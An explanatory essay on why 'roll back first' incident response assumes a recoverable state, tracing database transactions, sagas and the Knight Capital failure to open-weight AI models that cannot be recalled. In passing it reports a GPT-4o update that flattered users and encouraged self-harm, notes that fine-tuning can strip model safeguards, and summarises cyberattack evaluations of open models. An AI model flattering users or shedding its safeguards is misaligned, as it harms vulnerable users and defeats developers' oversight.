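# The rollback assumption in incident response and AI deployments that cannot be recalled

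## What does "roll back first, investigate second" take for granted?

Incident response means noticing when something an organisation runs begins to cause harm, limiting the damage, finding the cause and making a repeat less likely. Companies that run large online services have developed it into a discipline called site reliability engineering, which began at Google. The discipline's most familiar practice is to undo the latest change at once and look for the cause afterwards. This relies on the rollback assumption that a safe earlier state exists, that engineers can return to it quickly, and that the harm ends when they do. The assumption holds often enough for websites that engineers now roll back by reflex. AI developers also run websites and have the same reflex, but some of the things they release cannot be recalled.

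### An ordinary bad release

Newson (2017), in *Adventures in SRE-land*, describes a typical case from a first stint on call for Compute Engine, Google's service for renting out virtual machines. A colleague who ran software on those machines investigated a failed automated test and noticed something odd about a few of the machines. The developer on call told Newson. The group had no reason to think that only one customer was affected, so they declared an incident, which is an event that is causing or threatening harm and needs an organised response. Google assigns roles when an incident is declared. Newson took command, and within seven minutes someone from support had taken over external communication.

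Some of the group then worked out how far the problem reached while others traced it to one change in a release that was still spreading across the machines. They rolled the system back, returning it to an earlier version they believed to be safe, and Newson closed the incident. A postmortem followed, which is a written review of what happened, why, and what will change. The bug was subtle and its reach limited, but the review produced nine follow-up tasks.

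A rollback is one kind of mitigation, which is any action that reduces the harm of an incident, whether or not anyone understands the cause. The usual alternative is to roll forward, which means repairing the fault and shipping the repair as a new version. Newson's group did investigate before acting, but only enough to learn *which* change to undo. A fuller explanation of why that change had gone wrong could wait for the postmortem.

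### Why undoing comes first

*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's rule that when the releasing team finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release, it "rolls back first and investigates the problem second". Nobody treats a rollback request as an attack on whoever wrote the code or demands a justification beyond a description of the problem.

Hilton's advice to roll back first depends on rollbacks being easy to perform and on people trusting them to be low-risk. To maintain that trust, a team that has not rolled back for a few weeks should roll back a healthy release, so that it finds incompatible versions and broken automation before an incident.

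Hilton's main objection to rolling forward, which is tempting especially when the bug looks small, is that people have to work on the fix under pressure. With the developer's manager standing at the desk and another thousand users seeing errors every minute, somebody will almost certainly make a mistake in the coding, testing or deployment. Google has repeatedly seen hurried patches miss the original problem or make it worse. Even a patch that works can expose other bugs because it has skipped the usual testing, and it takes the service further from a known good state.

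Rolling back first also makes sense statistically, because a change made just before an outage is a likely trigger, even before anyone has investigated. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and new configurations another 31%. The next most common trigger, a change in user behavior, accounted for 9%.

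Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, generalises the idea to actions that help with many different outages. The most important property of these generic mitigations is that engineers can use them without fully understanding the fault. Rollback is the most common. Others include moving traffic away from a failing site, adding capacity, blocking a user or query that crashes the servers, and running the service in a reduced mode. Engineers still need to do some diagnosis, because moving traffic off a site that a new release has broken achieves little if the next site receives the same release half an hour later.

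Mace also measures success by time to mitigate instead of time to fix. She reasons that understanding is hard to speed up, since engineers who could find problems easily would mostly not have caused them, whereas a team can build broad, crude tools in advance. In an example from Google's *Incident Response*, engineers in London got an alert at 6:41 a.m. one Thursday that customers could not create new computing clusters. At 9:56 the team identified a corrupted software image as a plausible cause, but wrongly blamed the public store it seemed to come from. The bad copy was in Google's own cache, and European error rates did not reach zero until 12:11 p.m. Google estimates that a tool for rolling every image back to a known good state would have ended the incident by 10 a.m., even with the team still mistaken about the details.

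Other companies also use time to mitigation. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, for example, sets a target of under 30 minutes from the start of customer impact. The measure is more useful as a goal for people handling one incident than as a measure of performance across many. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations and statistical analysis to show that average times to mitigation are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends.

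The team still has to investigate after it has contained the problem. In May 2017 a developer noticed that a new version of Google Assistant was making Google Home speakers fetch voice-recognition files far too often, and stopped the release at 25% of users. The team blamed a known bug, raised the limit on server traffic and resumed the release. When errors came back, the team raised the limit again. By the first weekend of June the release had reached everyone and users were losing half their requests, until a manager raised the limit once more. Google counts three successful mitigations in the incident and concludes that the team should have held the release after the first until it knew the cause.

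### The arithmetic

A simple model captures most of the argument for speed:

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to mitigate)

The time to detect, or detection delay, runs from when the harm starts to when the people responsible discover it. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown gives a similar formula for ranking risks over a year, which multiplies the sum of the time to detect and the time to repair by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected.

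As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a bad release causes 1,000 failed requests a minute and the team takes 5 minutes to notice.

| Response | Minutes of harm | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back in 10 minutes | 5 + 10 | 15,000 |
| Ship a patch in 20 minutes, and it works | 5 + 20 | 25,000 |
| Ship a patch in 20 minutes, it fails, then roll back | 5 + 20 + 10 | 35,000 |
| Investigate for 60 minutes, then fix the fault instantly | 5 + 60 | 65,000 |
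| Roll back in 10 minutes, but the release was innocent; then investigate for 60 | 5 + 10 + 60 | 75,000 |

Compared with investigating first, rolling back first prevents 50,000 failures if the release is the cause and adds 10,000 if it isn't. With these numbers, rolling back first causes fewer failures on average whenever the chance that the release is the cause is greater than one in six. In Google's records, changes to programs or configurations caused 68% of outages. That figure isn't the chance that tonight's release is the cause, but it is far above one in six.

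The calculation counts only the ten minutes lost to a mistaken rollback, but a mitigation can also do damage. During a fifteen-minute global YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, and it set off a cascading failure. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues conclude from this that a mitigation's risk should be proportional to the outage's severity.

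The model also covers only the time up to mitigation. It omits any copies, users or effects that the response never reaches, but this matters little for most bad releases of a web service. The omission is safe when four premises hold.

### What has to be true

**A known-good state exists.** The old version ran yesterday without complaint, which is decent evidence that it is stable but much weaker evidence that it is secure. *Design for Recovery* (Joyner, McCune and colleagues) points out that rolling back an unstable release can reopen a security hole, so engineers sometimes have to prevent rollbacks. In one of its methods, each release has a security version number, and the component refuses any release whose number is below a stored minimum. Engineers raise the minimum one release after the security patch, because the patch may contain a bug and they may need to roll back. Until then, they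 have no version that they know to be both stable and secure.

**The operator controls every running copy.** Hilton's scenario is a service running as many instances behind a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic. The operator upgrades the service by stopping and restarting each instance, and can downgrade it the same way. Customers hold no copies of the software. But even an operator who owns all the machines can lose control of them. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), all of the company's services were down or badly degraded from 3:16 p.m. to 7:38 p.m. on 11 December 2024, because a new monitoring service had overwhelmed the Kubernetes control plane, the software that manages the company's servers. Feng, in *OpenAI Global Outage Postmortem*, notes that the control plane's failure then blocked a direct rollback.

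**Rolling back first assumes that the harm stops when the old version returns.** On 20 February 2026, starting at 17:48 UTC, the network company Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the internet routes of some customers who bring their own addresses to its service (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). Engineers reverted the change before it reached every customer, but this was not enough for around 300 blocks of addresses, because a software bug had removed their service configurations from Cloudflare's network. Engineers restored those configurations by hand at 23:03, more than five hours after the outage began.

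**Evidence survives the rollback.** O'Reilly's *Carrying out incident analysis* notes that the team has often rolled back the very thing it needs to examine. With ordinary software this is tolerable, because engineers can run the archived faulty release again on a test machine and read the logs if someone kept them. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause first, but still to preserve evidence such as logs. The conditions that triggered the fault are harder to preserve. Some failures occur only when a system has reached a particular state by a particular path, and restarting it erases that state. If the cause is an intruder rather than a bug, Joyner and colleagues warn, a hasty clean-up can also alert the intruder.

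### A state, not a version

Cloudflare's 300 address blocks illustrate a more general objection, that a rollback button for a live web service cannot be made safe at all. On this view, a running service has only a current state, not a version to go back to. That state includes the code and everything the code has touched: databases, caches, users' browsers, and other copies of the service. A rollback restores the code but leaves the rest as it is.

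Restoring an earlier version of a program does not guarantee that its data is intact. Suppose a program looks up a number by first checking a cache, a fast temporary store. If the cache is empty, the program reads the number from the database, saves a copy in the cache and returns it. The next version has a bug that writes the letter "x" into the cache instead of the number, and the program crashes when it tries to read "x" as a number. The team restores the first version, which finds "x" in the cache and crashes in the same way. The database still holds the right value, so new code that ignores the bad entry and rereads the database would fix the problem, but deploying that code would be a roll forward rather than a rollback.

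The second half of the objection is that developers will take more foolish risks if they believe they can quickly reverse any mistake, and that a prominent button makes careless use in a panic more likely.

It seems clear that a rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new release wrote. That is enough for the many bad releases that crash or run slowly without writing anything harmful. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an engineer whose well-tested release took down a critical service for only four minutes because the engineer rolled back immediately. Whether a rollback is enough depends on what the release wrote, and where, before it was undone. Google's own advice allows for cases where it isn't. When a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the whole system can be better than keeping it running.

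Engineers have practical solutions to the problem, all of which they must prepare before the release. The first is to release gradually. If only 1% of traffic reaches the bad version in the illustration above, it causes 10 failures a minute, and a rollback after the same 15 minutes leaves 150 failed requests instead of 15,000, along with less bad data. Cloudflare now releases changes in waves to the system that runs its customers' code, so that a harmful change should hit a small percentage of non-paying customers before software detects and reverses it.

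Another answer is an off switch. Developers ship the new code disabled, turn it on for a growing share of requests, and turn it off if it causes problems, without rolling back the rest of the release. Turning it off doesn't repair data the code has already damaged, but it stops the damage from growing and gives the team time to write a careful repair. Walcer and colleagues want engineers to identify a "big red button" of this sort before any risky change. In one case at Google, the button was the power cord of a desktop computer from which a bad change was about to spread, and an engineer narrowly averted a major outage by unplugging it.

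Changes to a database's schema, the layout of its tables, need more care, because old code may not work with a new layout. Hilton's solution is to split the release in two. Starting from version *v*, the team builds *v+1*, whose only change is that it can also handle the new layout. The team releases *v+1*, then changes the database, and then releases *v+2*, which adds the features that use the new layout. If *v+2* fails, the team goes back to *v+1* and leaves the database alone. Doing these steps in the wrong order can cause an outage. In March 2022 Google removed a database field after deleting all the code that used it, but one part of the system updated slowly and was still running the old code. The resulting payments outage led to the postponement of a Pokémon GO event.

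All of these techniques work by keeping the effects of a change inside systems that the operator controls. Database theorists recognised long ago that some effects cannot be contained this way, and AI developers now face the problem in four forms. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can take the file down but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. If one of those people fine-tunes the model, meaning they train it further, a flaw in the original may pass into a new model that the original developer doesn't know about. If a doctor or a bank has already acted on a model's output, restoring a better model improves later answers but doesn't undo that decision. And an AI agent, a system that takes actions through other software, may have sent messages, moved money or deleted files before anyone thinks of stopping it.

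## Which computer actions could never be rolled back?

Database designers ran into the limits of undoing changes in the 1970s, when Jim Gray and colleagues at IBM were working out how databases could survive a crash halfway through an update. According to Lindsay's *Jim Gray at IBM*, businesses could not have moved from paper records to live databases without this work. Its basic unit is the transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. To move $100 between two accounts, a program subtracts it from one balance and adds it to the other. If the program fails between the two steps, the database undoes the subtraction. If both steps succeed, the transaction commits and its changes become permanent.

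A database can undo an unfinished transaction because it keeps a log. Before changing a record, it writes the old and new values to storage that survives crashes, so it can work backwards through the log and restore the old values. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but could not bring the Minotaur he had killed back to life.

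### Three kinds of action

Gray classified the actions in a transaction by what has to happen to them if the transaction fails.

| Kind of action | If the transaction fails | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Nobody needs to undo it | Writing to a temporary file |
| Protected | The system can and must undo it | Changing a database record |
| Real | Nobody can undo it | Paying out cash, moving part of an airplane's wing |

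A change to a database record can be undone only until its transaction commits. Gray counts the commit as a real action. After that, only another transaction can alter the result. If a payroll program has underpaid someone, it makes a second payment for the difference. This is called compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Accountants had worked this way for centuries. They mark an error and add a correcting entry, never altering the original, so that anyone can see both.

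Compensation works much better for some actions than for others. In *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, an interview in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray mentions handing over a dollar bill, drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile. The dollar comes back if the other person agrees to return it, but the hole is harder to repair. Lindsay suggests that the compensation for the missile could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Firing the missile is an irreversible action, meaning that no later action can fully reverse its effects.

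A database cannot take back a real action, such as paying out cash, so Gray's rule is to postpone it until the transaction commits. When the program reaches the instruction to pay, the database only adds it to a numbered list, which it works through after the commit. If a crash interrupts this work, the system uses the numbers to discard duplicates, so it doesn't pay the customer twice. AI developers apply the same principle when they hold back a release until they have checked it, but Gray's rule only ensures that the transaction has finished, not that paying the customer was the right decision.

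### The output commit problem

Postponing an action is fairly simple when one database controls the whole task. It is harder when programs on several computers work together by exchanging messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, covers this case in detail. Each running program, or process, periodically saves its state as a checkpoint. After a crash, it restarts from a checkpoint instead of from the beginning.

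If a process sends a message, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it made before sending, it has no record of a message that another process has already received. To make the two consistent again, the receiver must also go back to a point before the message arrived. If the receiver has since sent messages of its own, the processes that received them must go back too. In the worst case, this domino effect takes the whole computation back to its start. Engineers can prevent it by coordinating the checkpoints, but every process can go back even without coordination.

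The world outside the computers cannot. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which has no way to recover money it has dispensed. With invented figures, the failure would go like this:

1. At 12:00 the bank's computer saves a checkpoint in which a customer has $500.
2. At 12:03 the customer asks for $100. The computer lowers the balance to $400 and instructs the machine to pay.
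3. The machine pays out the $100.
4. At 12:04 the computer crashes and restarts from the checkpoint. The balance is $500 again, and the customer also has the cash.

To prevent this, the computer must save information after it lowers the balance and before it sends the instruction to pay. That information must be enough to return the computer to the $400 state after any failure the designers want it to survive. The computer then never has to undo the state from which it sent the instruction. Researchers call the need for this guarantee the output commit problem.

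The computer can meet the requirement by saving a new checkpoint, or by logging what has happened since the last one and replaying it after a crash. Replay works only if the log includes everything that might turn out differently the second time, such as the order in which messages arrived. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) gives the example of a program that tosses a coin. It displays "heads", crashes, tosses again during recovery and displays "tails". A correct run could display either result, but not both. To prevent this, the program has to save the result of the toss before displaying it. It also has to save whatever users type, since they may not type it again.

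This precaution delays every output. If the processes coordinate their checkpoints, all of them have to save their state before any of them can release a result to the outside world. A system that logs events as they happen can release results sooner, but it runs more slowly the rest of the time if it has to wait for each log entry. The slowdown can be modest. Lowell and colleagues measured 0 to 12% in several real applications, with protection against failures that simply stop the program.

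Faults that corrupt a program before stopping it are much harder to handle. Suppose a bug damages a program's memory, the program saves its state so it can safely display something, and then the damage makes it crash. The saved state contains the damage, so the program restarts and crashes again. To recover, it would have to go back to a state from before the damage, but it has already shown the user something that depends on the later state. Lowell and colleagues found that in more than 90% of application faults, a program could not both save enough to protect its output and discard enough to escape the fault. For operating system faults, the figure was 3 to 15%. Even this analysis assumes that the program crashes before it displays anything wrong.

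### Sagas and their compensations

Waiting becomes impractical when a task lasts for days. A database normally locks the records a running transaction has changed so that nobody else can use the unfinished results. Without locks, a second transaction might read those results and commit, and the database could not undo the first transaction without undoing the second, which is already permanent. Locking records for a second or two is tolerable, but Gray considers a travel agent who takes much longer to book a customer's flights, car and hotel. The airline won't leave seats locked while the agent negotiates with hotels, so each booking has to commit separately. If the customer cancels the trip, the agent has to cancel each booking with a new transaction.

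Gray proposed that the system should log the matching cancellation whenever it completes a booking. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this approach under the name of sagas, as Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, recount. A saga divides a long task into a series of transactions, *T₁*, *T₂*, *T₃* and so on, and pairs each with a compensation, *C₁*, *C₂*, *C₃*. If *T₄* fails, the sequence becomes:

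*T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁*

*T₄* needs no compensation, because it is a transaction in its own right and the database undoes it in the usual way.

Colombo and Pace use the example of an online bookshop. The shop takes the books out of stock, then packs them and charges the customer at the same time, then orders a courier. If it cannot get a courier, it unpacks the books and refunds the customer, and only then adds the books back to the stock and e-mails the customer. These undoing steps, called compensations, normally run in reverse order because each may depend on the one before it. For example, the shop should not list a book as available while it is still in a sealed parcel.

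A saga compensates for a completed step by adding another, so it doesn't restore the earlier state as a database does when it undoes an unfinished transaction. If a bank reverses a transfer, the account still shows the transfer and its reversal, and perhaps a fee.

The compensation may also fail. If a customer cancels after the courier has left, the bookshop may only be able to apologise. Colombo and Pace's bookshop notifies a human operator when a compensation fails. Gray had similarly suggested a compensating transaction that sends somebody the message "Help, I can't handle this". He admitted that this might not seem very satisfying but thought it better than handling the whole recovery by hand, because the system would at least have recorded what it had done and what remained to undo.

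Even a compensation that runs perfectly may come too late, because other people can see and use the result of each step before the saga ends. Suppose a saga pays 100 euros into an empty account and the owner immediately transfers 90 of them out. The saga then fails and its compensation has to take the 100 euros back, but the account holds only 10.

Restoring the old balance of zero would be wrong, since it would wipe out the record of the owner's transfer. Gray proposed logging the change ("add 100") instead of the old and new balances. The compensation then subtracts 100, which correctly leaves the account at minus 90. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order, but Gray noted that nobody knew how far the method would generalise. It also corrects only the books, so somebody still has to recover the 90 euros or absorb the loss. Designers of recovery systems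 for AI agents have also adopted the pairing of actions with compensations, so they face both problems.

### Undoing what users have already read

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail server that dealt with this second difficulty. It was meant to help operators who had misconfigured a server or installed a bad upgrade. They could already restore a backup, but they would lose all the mail that had arrived since the backup was made.

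Their system sits between the users and the mail server and logs each request. When something goes wrong, the operator rewinds the server's entire storage to a point before the fault, repairs the server, and replays the logged requests. The log records what users wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the faulty server did, so replay can deliver mail that the server lost the first time.

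However, a repair can change what users have already seen. If the operator fixes a spam filter, for example, replay may remove a message that somebody read this morning. To detect this, the system records what it originally showed each user, mostly as short digital fingerprints, and compares that record with the results of the replay. It ignores new messages and changes of order. If a message the user saw is now missing or different, the system puts a note in the mailbox with an apology and an explanation of what changed and why the change was necessary.

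Brown and Patterson thought users would accept such changes if they got an explanation, since virus filters were already replacing messages with explanatory notes. They measured the system on simulated mail traffic, so they did not test whether real users would accept the changes.

Users may also have acted on what they read, for example by deleting a message because of something in it that the repair has now changed. The system is designed to cancel the deletion, inform the user, and let them decide what to do. Its rule for rejected mail is even more cautious. Once a sender has received a final notice that the server could not deliver a message, the system does not deliver that message during a replay, because the sender may already have responded to the notice, perhaps by sending the message again to another address.

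The system therefore delays the final notice, typically by four hours, and immediately sends a provisional one saying that delivery has failed but the server will keep trying. An operator who corrects the mistake within those four hours can still deliver the mail normally. Like Gray's postponed actions, the final notice is kept inside the system for as long as possible, and the provisional notice makes the wait easier to bear.

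All this was practical even in 2003. The log needed about 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, although rewinding a server with 10,000 users took nearly ten minutes and replaying half an hour of peak traffic took more than twenty. Brown and Patterson did not intend to tackle "unsending" mail that had already left for other people's servers.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

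Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange by writing code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the order marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. The gradual release gave no protection because the exchange's program was not due to start until 1 August.

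From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Customers' orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

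Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Stopping the router ended the flow of orders but left Knight with the positions. A firm that has bought shares by mistake can sell them again, but only at the price somebody will then pay, so it has to compensate for the mistake with a new trade that has its own cost. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. Other investors also traded at prices that Knight's orders had distorted. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some of those investors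 did better than they otherwise would have, and others did worse.

Removing the new code is an awkward case for the practice of rolling back first. Staff had good reason to suspect the latest release, and it had triggered the failure. But the fault was on the one server that had missed the new code, and the old version was no longer safe on any server because incoming orders now used the flag for something else.

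In the earlier illustration of a bad web release, with 1,000 failures a minute, a mistaken rollback wasted only ten minutes, so rolling back first was the better choice if its chance of working was above one in six. Suppose instead that a mistaken rollback spreads a fault from one server to all eight, that traffic is evenly divided among them, and that the team still needs 60 minutes to find the cause. The mistake then adds 430,000 failures instead of 10,000, and rolling back first is better only if its chance of working is above about 90%. A team that noticed the jump and quickly restored the release would add far fewer failures.

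The router stayed connected to the market while Knight's staff looked for the cause of the problem. Disconnecting it would have stopped the orders even if no one knew which server was at fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

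## What can a developer still do after publishing a model's weights?

Knight's staff could have disconnected the faulty router because Knight owned it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can shut the model down for the same reason. It loses that control when it publishes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can still delete the published file or release a better version, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it.

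### Hosted models and published ones

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list five groups of measures an AI company can take if a model turns out to be dangerous after release: restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They wrote the list for companies that control access to their models and excluded open models, for which they consider these restrictions "largely unenforceable". The table applies the list to both kinds of model and adds a change of version.

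| Response | On the developer's servers | On somebody else's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or admit only approved customers | There are no accounts to block |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Only the holder's computing budget limits use |
| Limit features, filter outputs | Block dangerous answers, stop customers from fine-tuning | The holder can switch off filters and fine-tune freely |
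| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications and close offenders' accounts | A licence can forbid a use, but the developer cannot see it |
| Replace the version | Send every request to another model | The holder chooses whether to change |
| Shut down | Stop serving the model | Downloads stop, but copies keep running |

Even a simple limit on how often customers can call a model works only if the developer controls the servers. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit. Programs that call the model repeatedly used to stall after a few minutes, but they now run well enough to carry out cyberattacks and a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few approved customers, such as emergency services, and takes several months to identify the attackers and add further restrictions. Restoring the limit would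 not have affected attackers with their own copy of the weights, because they could run the model without the company's servers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a hosted OpenAI model with an open-weight one. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model, in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. A corrected version would have reached only the people who chose to download it.

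A developer can also withdraw a hosted model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, as five US senators (2026) later wrote to the administration. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

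The government was reacting to a reported jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was too narrow to justify recalling a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Both models were back within eighteen days. A reversible shutdown is easier to justify on weak evidence, although customers bear the consequences if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

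Companies may also be slow to withdraw a model that their customers depend on. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other products depended on them. They expect more hesitation when a shutdown would break customers' systems, so they want developers to agree on fallbacks with customers in advance.

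The right-hand column of the table fully applies only to private copies. The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent access from the developer or a hosting company. The developer keeps every control over its own service, and each hosting company has the same controls over its own.

### Takedown and recall

Deleting a published model is a takedown, which stops new downloads from that page but leaves existing copies untouched. A recall also tries to get existing copies out of use. Microsoft has withdrawn published models at least twice, and both times other people kept copies available.

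On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers announced a language model called WizardLM-2, then deleted it within hours. The next day, in a post reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised for accidentally missing toxicity testing, a required check for harmful output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concludes that nobody can now effectively remove it from the internet.

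OctoAI, an outside company, had already started renting out access to WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it. That same week, OctoAI published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, which reported results for the kind of test that Microsoft had skipped. OctoAI planned to keep changing which model it offered under the same name, so it listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model from which Microsoft had made it. Anyone searching for copies of WizardLM-2 by name would have missed this one.

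The second withdrawal followed actual misuse. Microsoft published VibeVoice, a system that turns text into realistic speech, on 25 August 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced on 5 September that it had found people using the system in ways it had not intended and had removed the text-to-speech code. Somebody had uploaded a copy of the largest VibeVoice model on 4 September, and the Hugging Face collection *vibevoice-models* still includes it.

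Volunteers also preserved the code. The version brenth82 republished in *VibeVoice* includes unofficial fine-tuning tools, so the code became easier to adapt after Microsoft withdrew it. According to *vibevoice-models*, Microsoft had released the large model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, so the people who preserved it had Microsoft's permission.

Microsoft still offers a smaller version of the model on its *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face. If the description in *vibevoice-models* is right, the copies also add an audible notice that AI generated the speech and a watermark that listeners cannot hear. These protections work without Microsoft having to find the copies, though whoever holds a copy can try to remove them.

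A takedown still does some good. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when its developer stops offering it, and casual users may not bother to look for a copy. To account for the rest, the earlier formula for the harm of a bad release needs another term:

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to mitigate) + rate × residual exposure × time the copies stay in use

Residual exposure is the share of copies, users or effects that the response cannot reach, which here means the share of misuse that continues after the takedown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misuse a model 100 times a day, that the developer takes six days to notice the misuse and delete the model, and that 30% of the misuse then continues for a year. There would be 600 cases in the first six days and 10,950 in the following year. Halving the response time would prevent 300 cases, while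 getting enough copies removed to bring the 30% down to 20% would prevent 3,650.

A faster takedown leaves less time for copying, but people still copied WizardLM-2, which was online for only a few hours. Counting copies is also a poor way to estimate residual exposure, because the people misusing a model have the least reason to delete theirs.

### Why a corrected version leaves the old one in place

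When a company rolls a hosted service forward to a fixed version, every user gets the fix. Releasing a corrected open-weight model leaves existing copies of the faulty one working. Honest users may delay switching because the new model needs testing and might behave differently in other ways, and dishonest users may prefer the faulty version.

Another weakness of publishing a version with stronger safeguards is that users can remove them. Casper and colleagues say that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable filters that run alongside a model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights, but further training can reverse it, and people have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A developer can at most make removal laborious,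 and has to do that before release.

Old weights can also become more dangerous without anyone changing them. O'Brien and colleagues explain that researchers keep finding ways to make an existing model more capable, such as connecting it to other software, running it repeatedly as an agent, or automating the search for effective instructions. A test before release measures what the model can do with the methods known at the time, so a model that its developer believed to be safe may no longer be safe if a better method appears a year later. A company that hosts the model can then restrict it, but a developer that has published the weights cannot.

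How much this matters depends on what open models can do. In cybersecurity, they are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model that was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

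In July, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, so the result is better evidence about small, weakly defended companies than about well-protected ones.

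Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. At the time, people could use the model only through Moonshot's service, so Moonshot could have strengthened the safeguards for everyone. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Any improvement it makes now will reach only its own service and future downloads.

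### What a legal recall could achieve

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act goes beyond takedown by letting the European Commission ask a provider to limit the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The power covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to a European Commission guide, the rules for such models also apply to providers based outside the EU and those who give their models away.

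It is less clear what recalling a model would involve. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, defines recall and withdrawal for an AI *system*, such as a finished product, but not for the model inside it. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop anyone in the supply chain from making it available, which for a published model is roughly a takedown. Recalling a system means any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use.

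If the Commission applied that definition to open weights, a provider could plausibly comply without retrieving many copies. It could delete the file, write to its known customers and ask hosting sites to remove their copies. These steps would aim at a recall even if thousands of copies kept running. The definition also concerns systems in the hands of "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it might not cover a hobbyist's copy at home. Article 93 is addressed to the provider, who cannot disable a stranger's copy.

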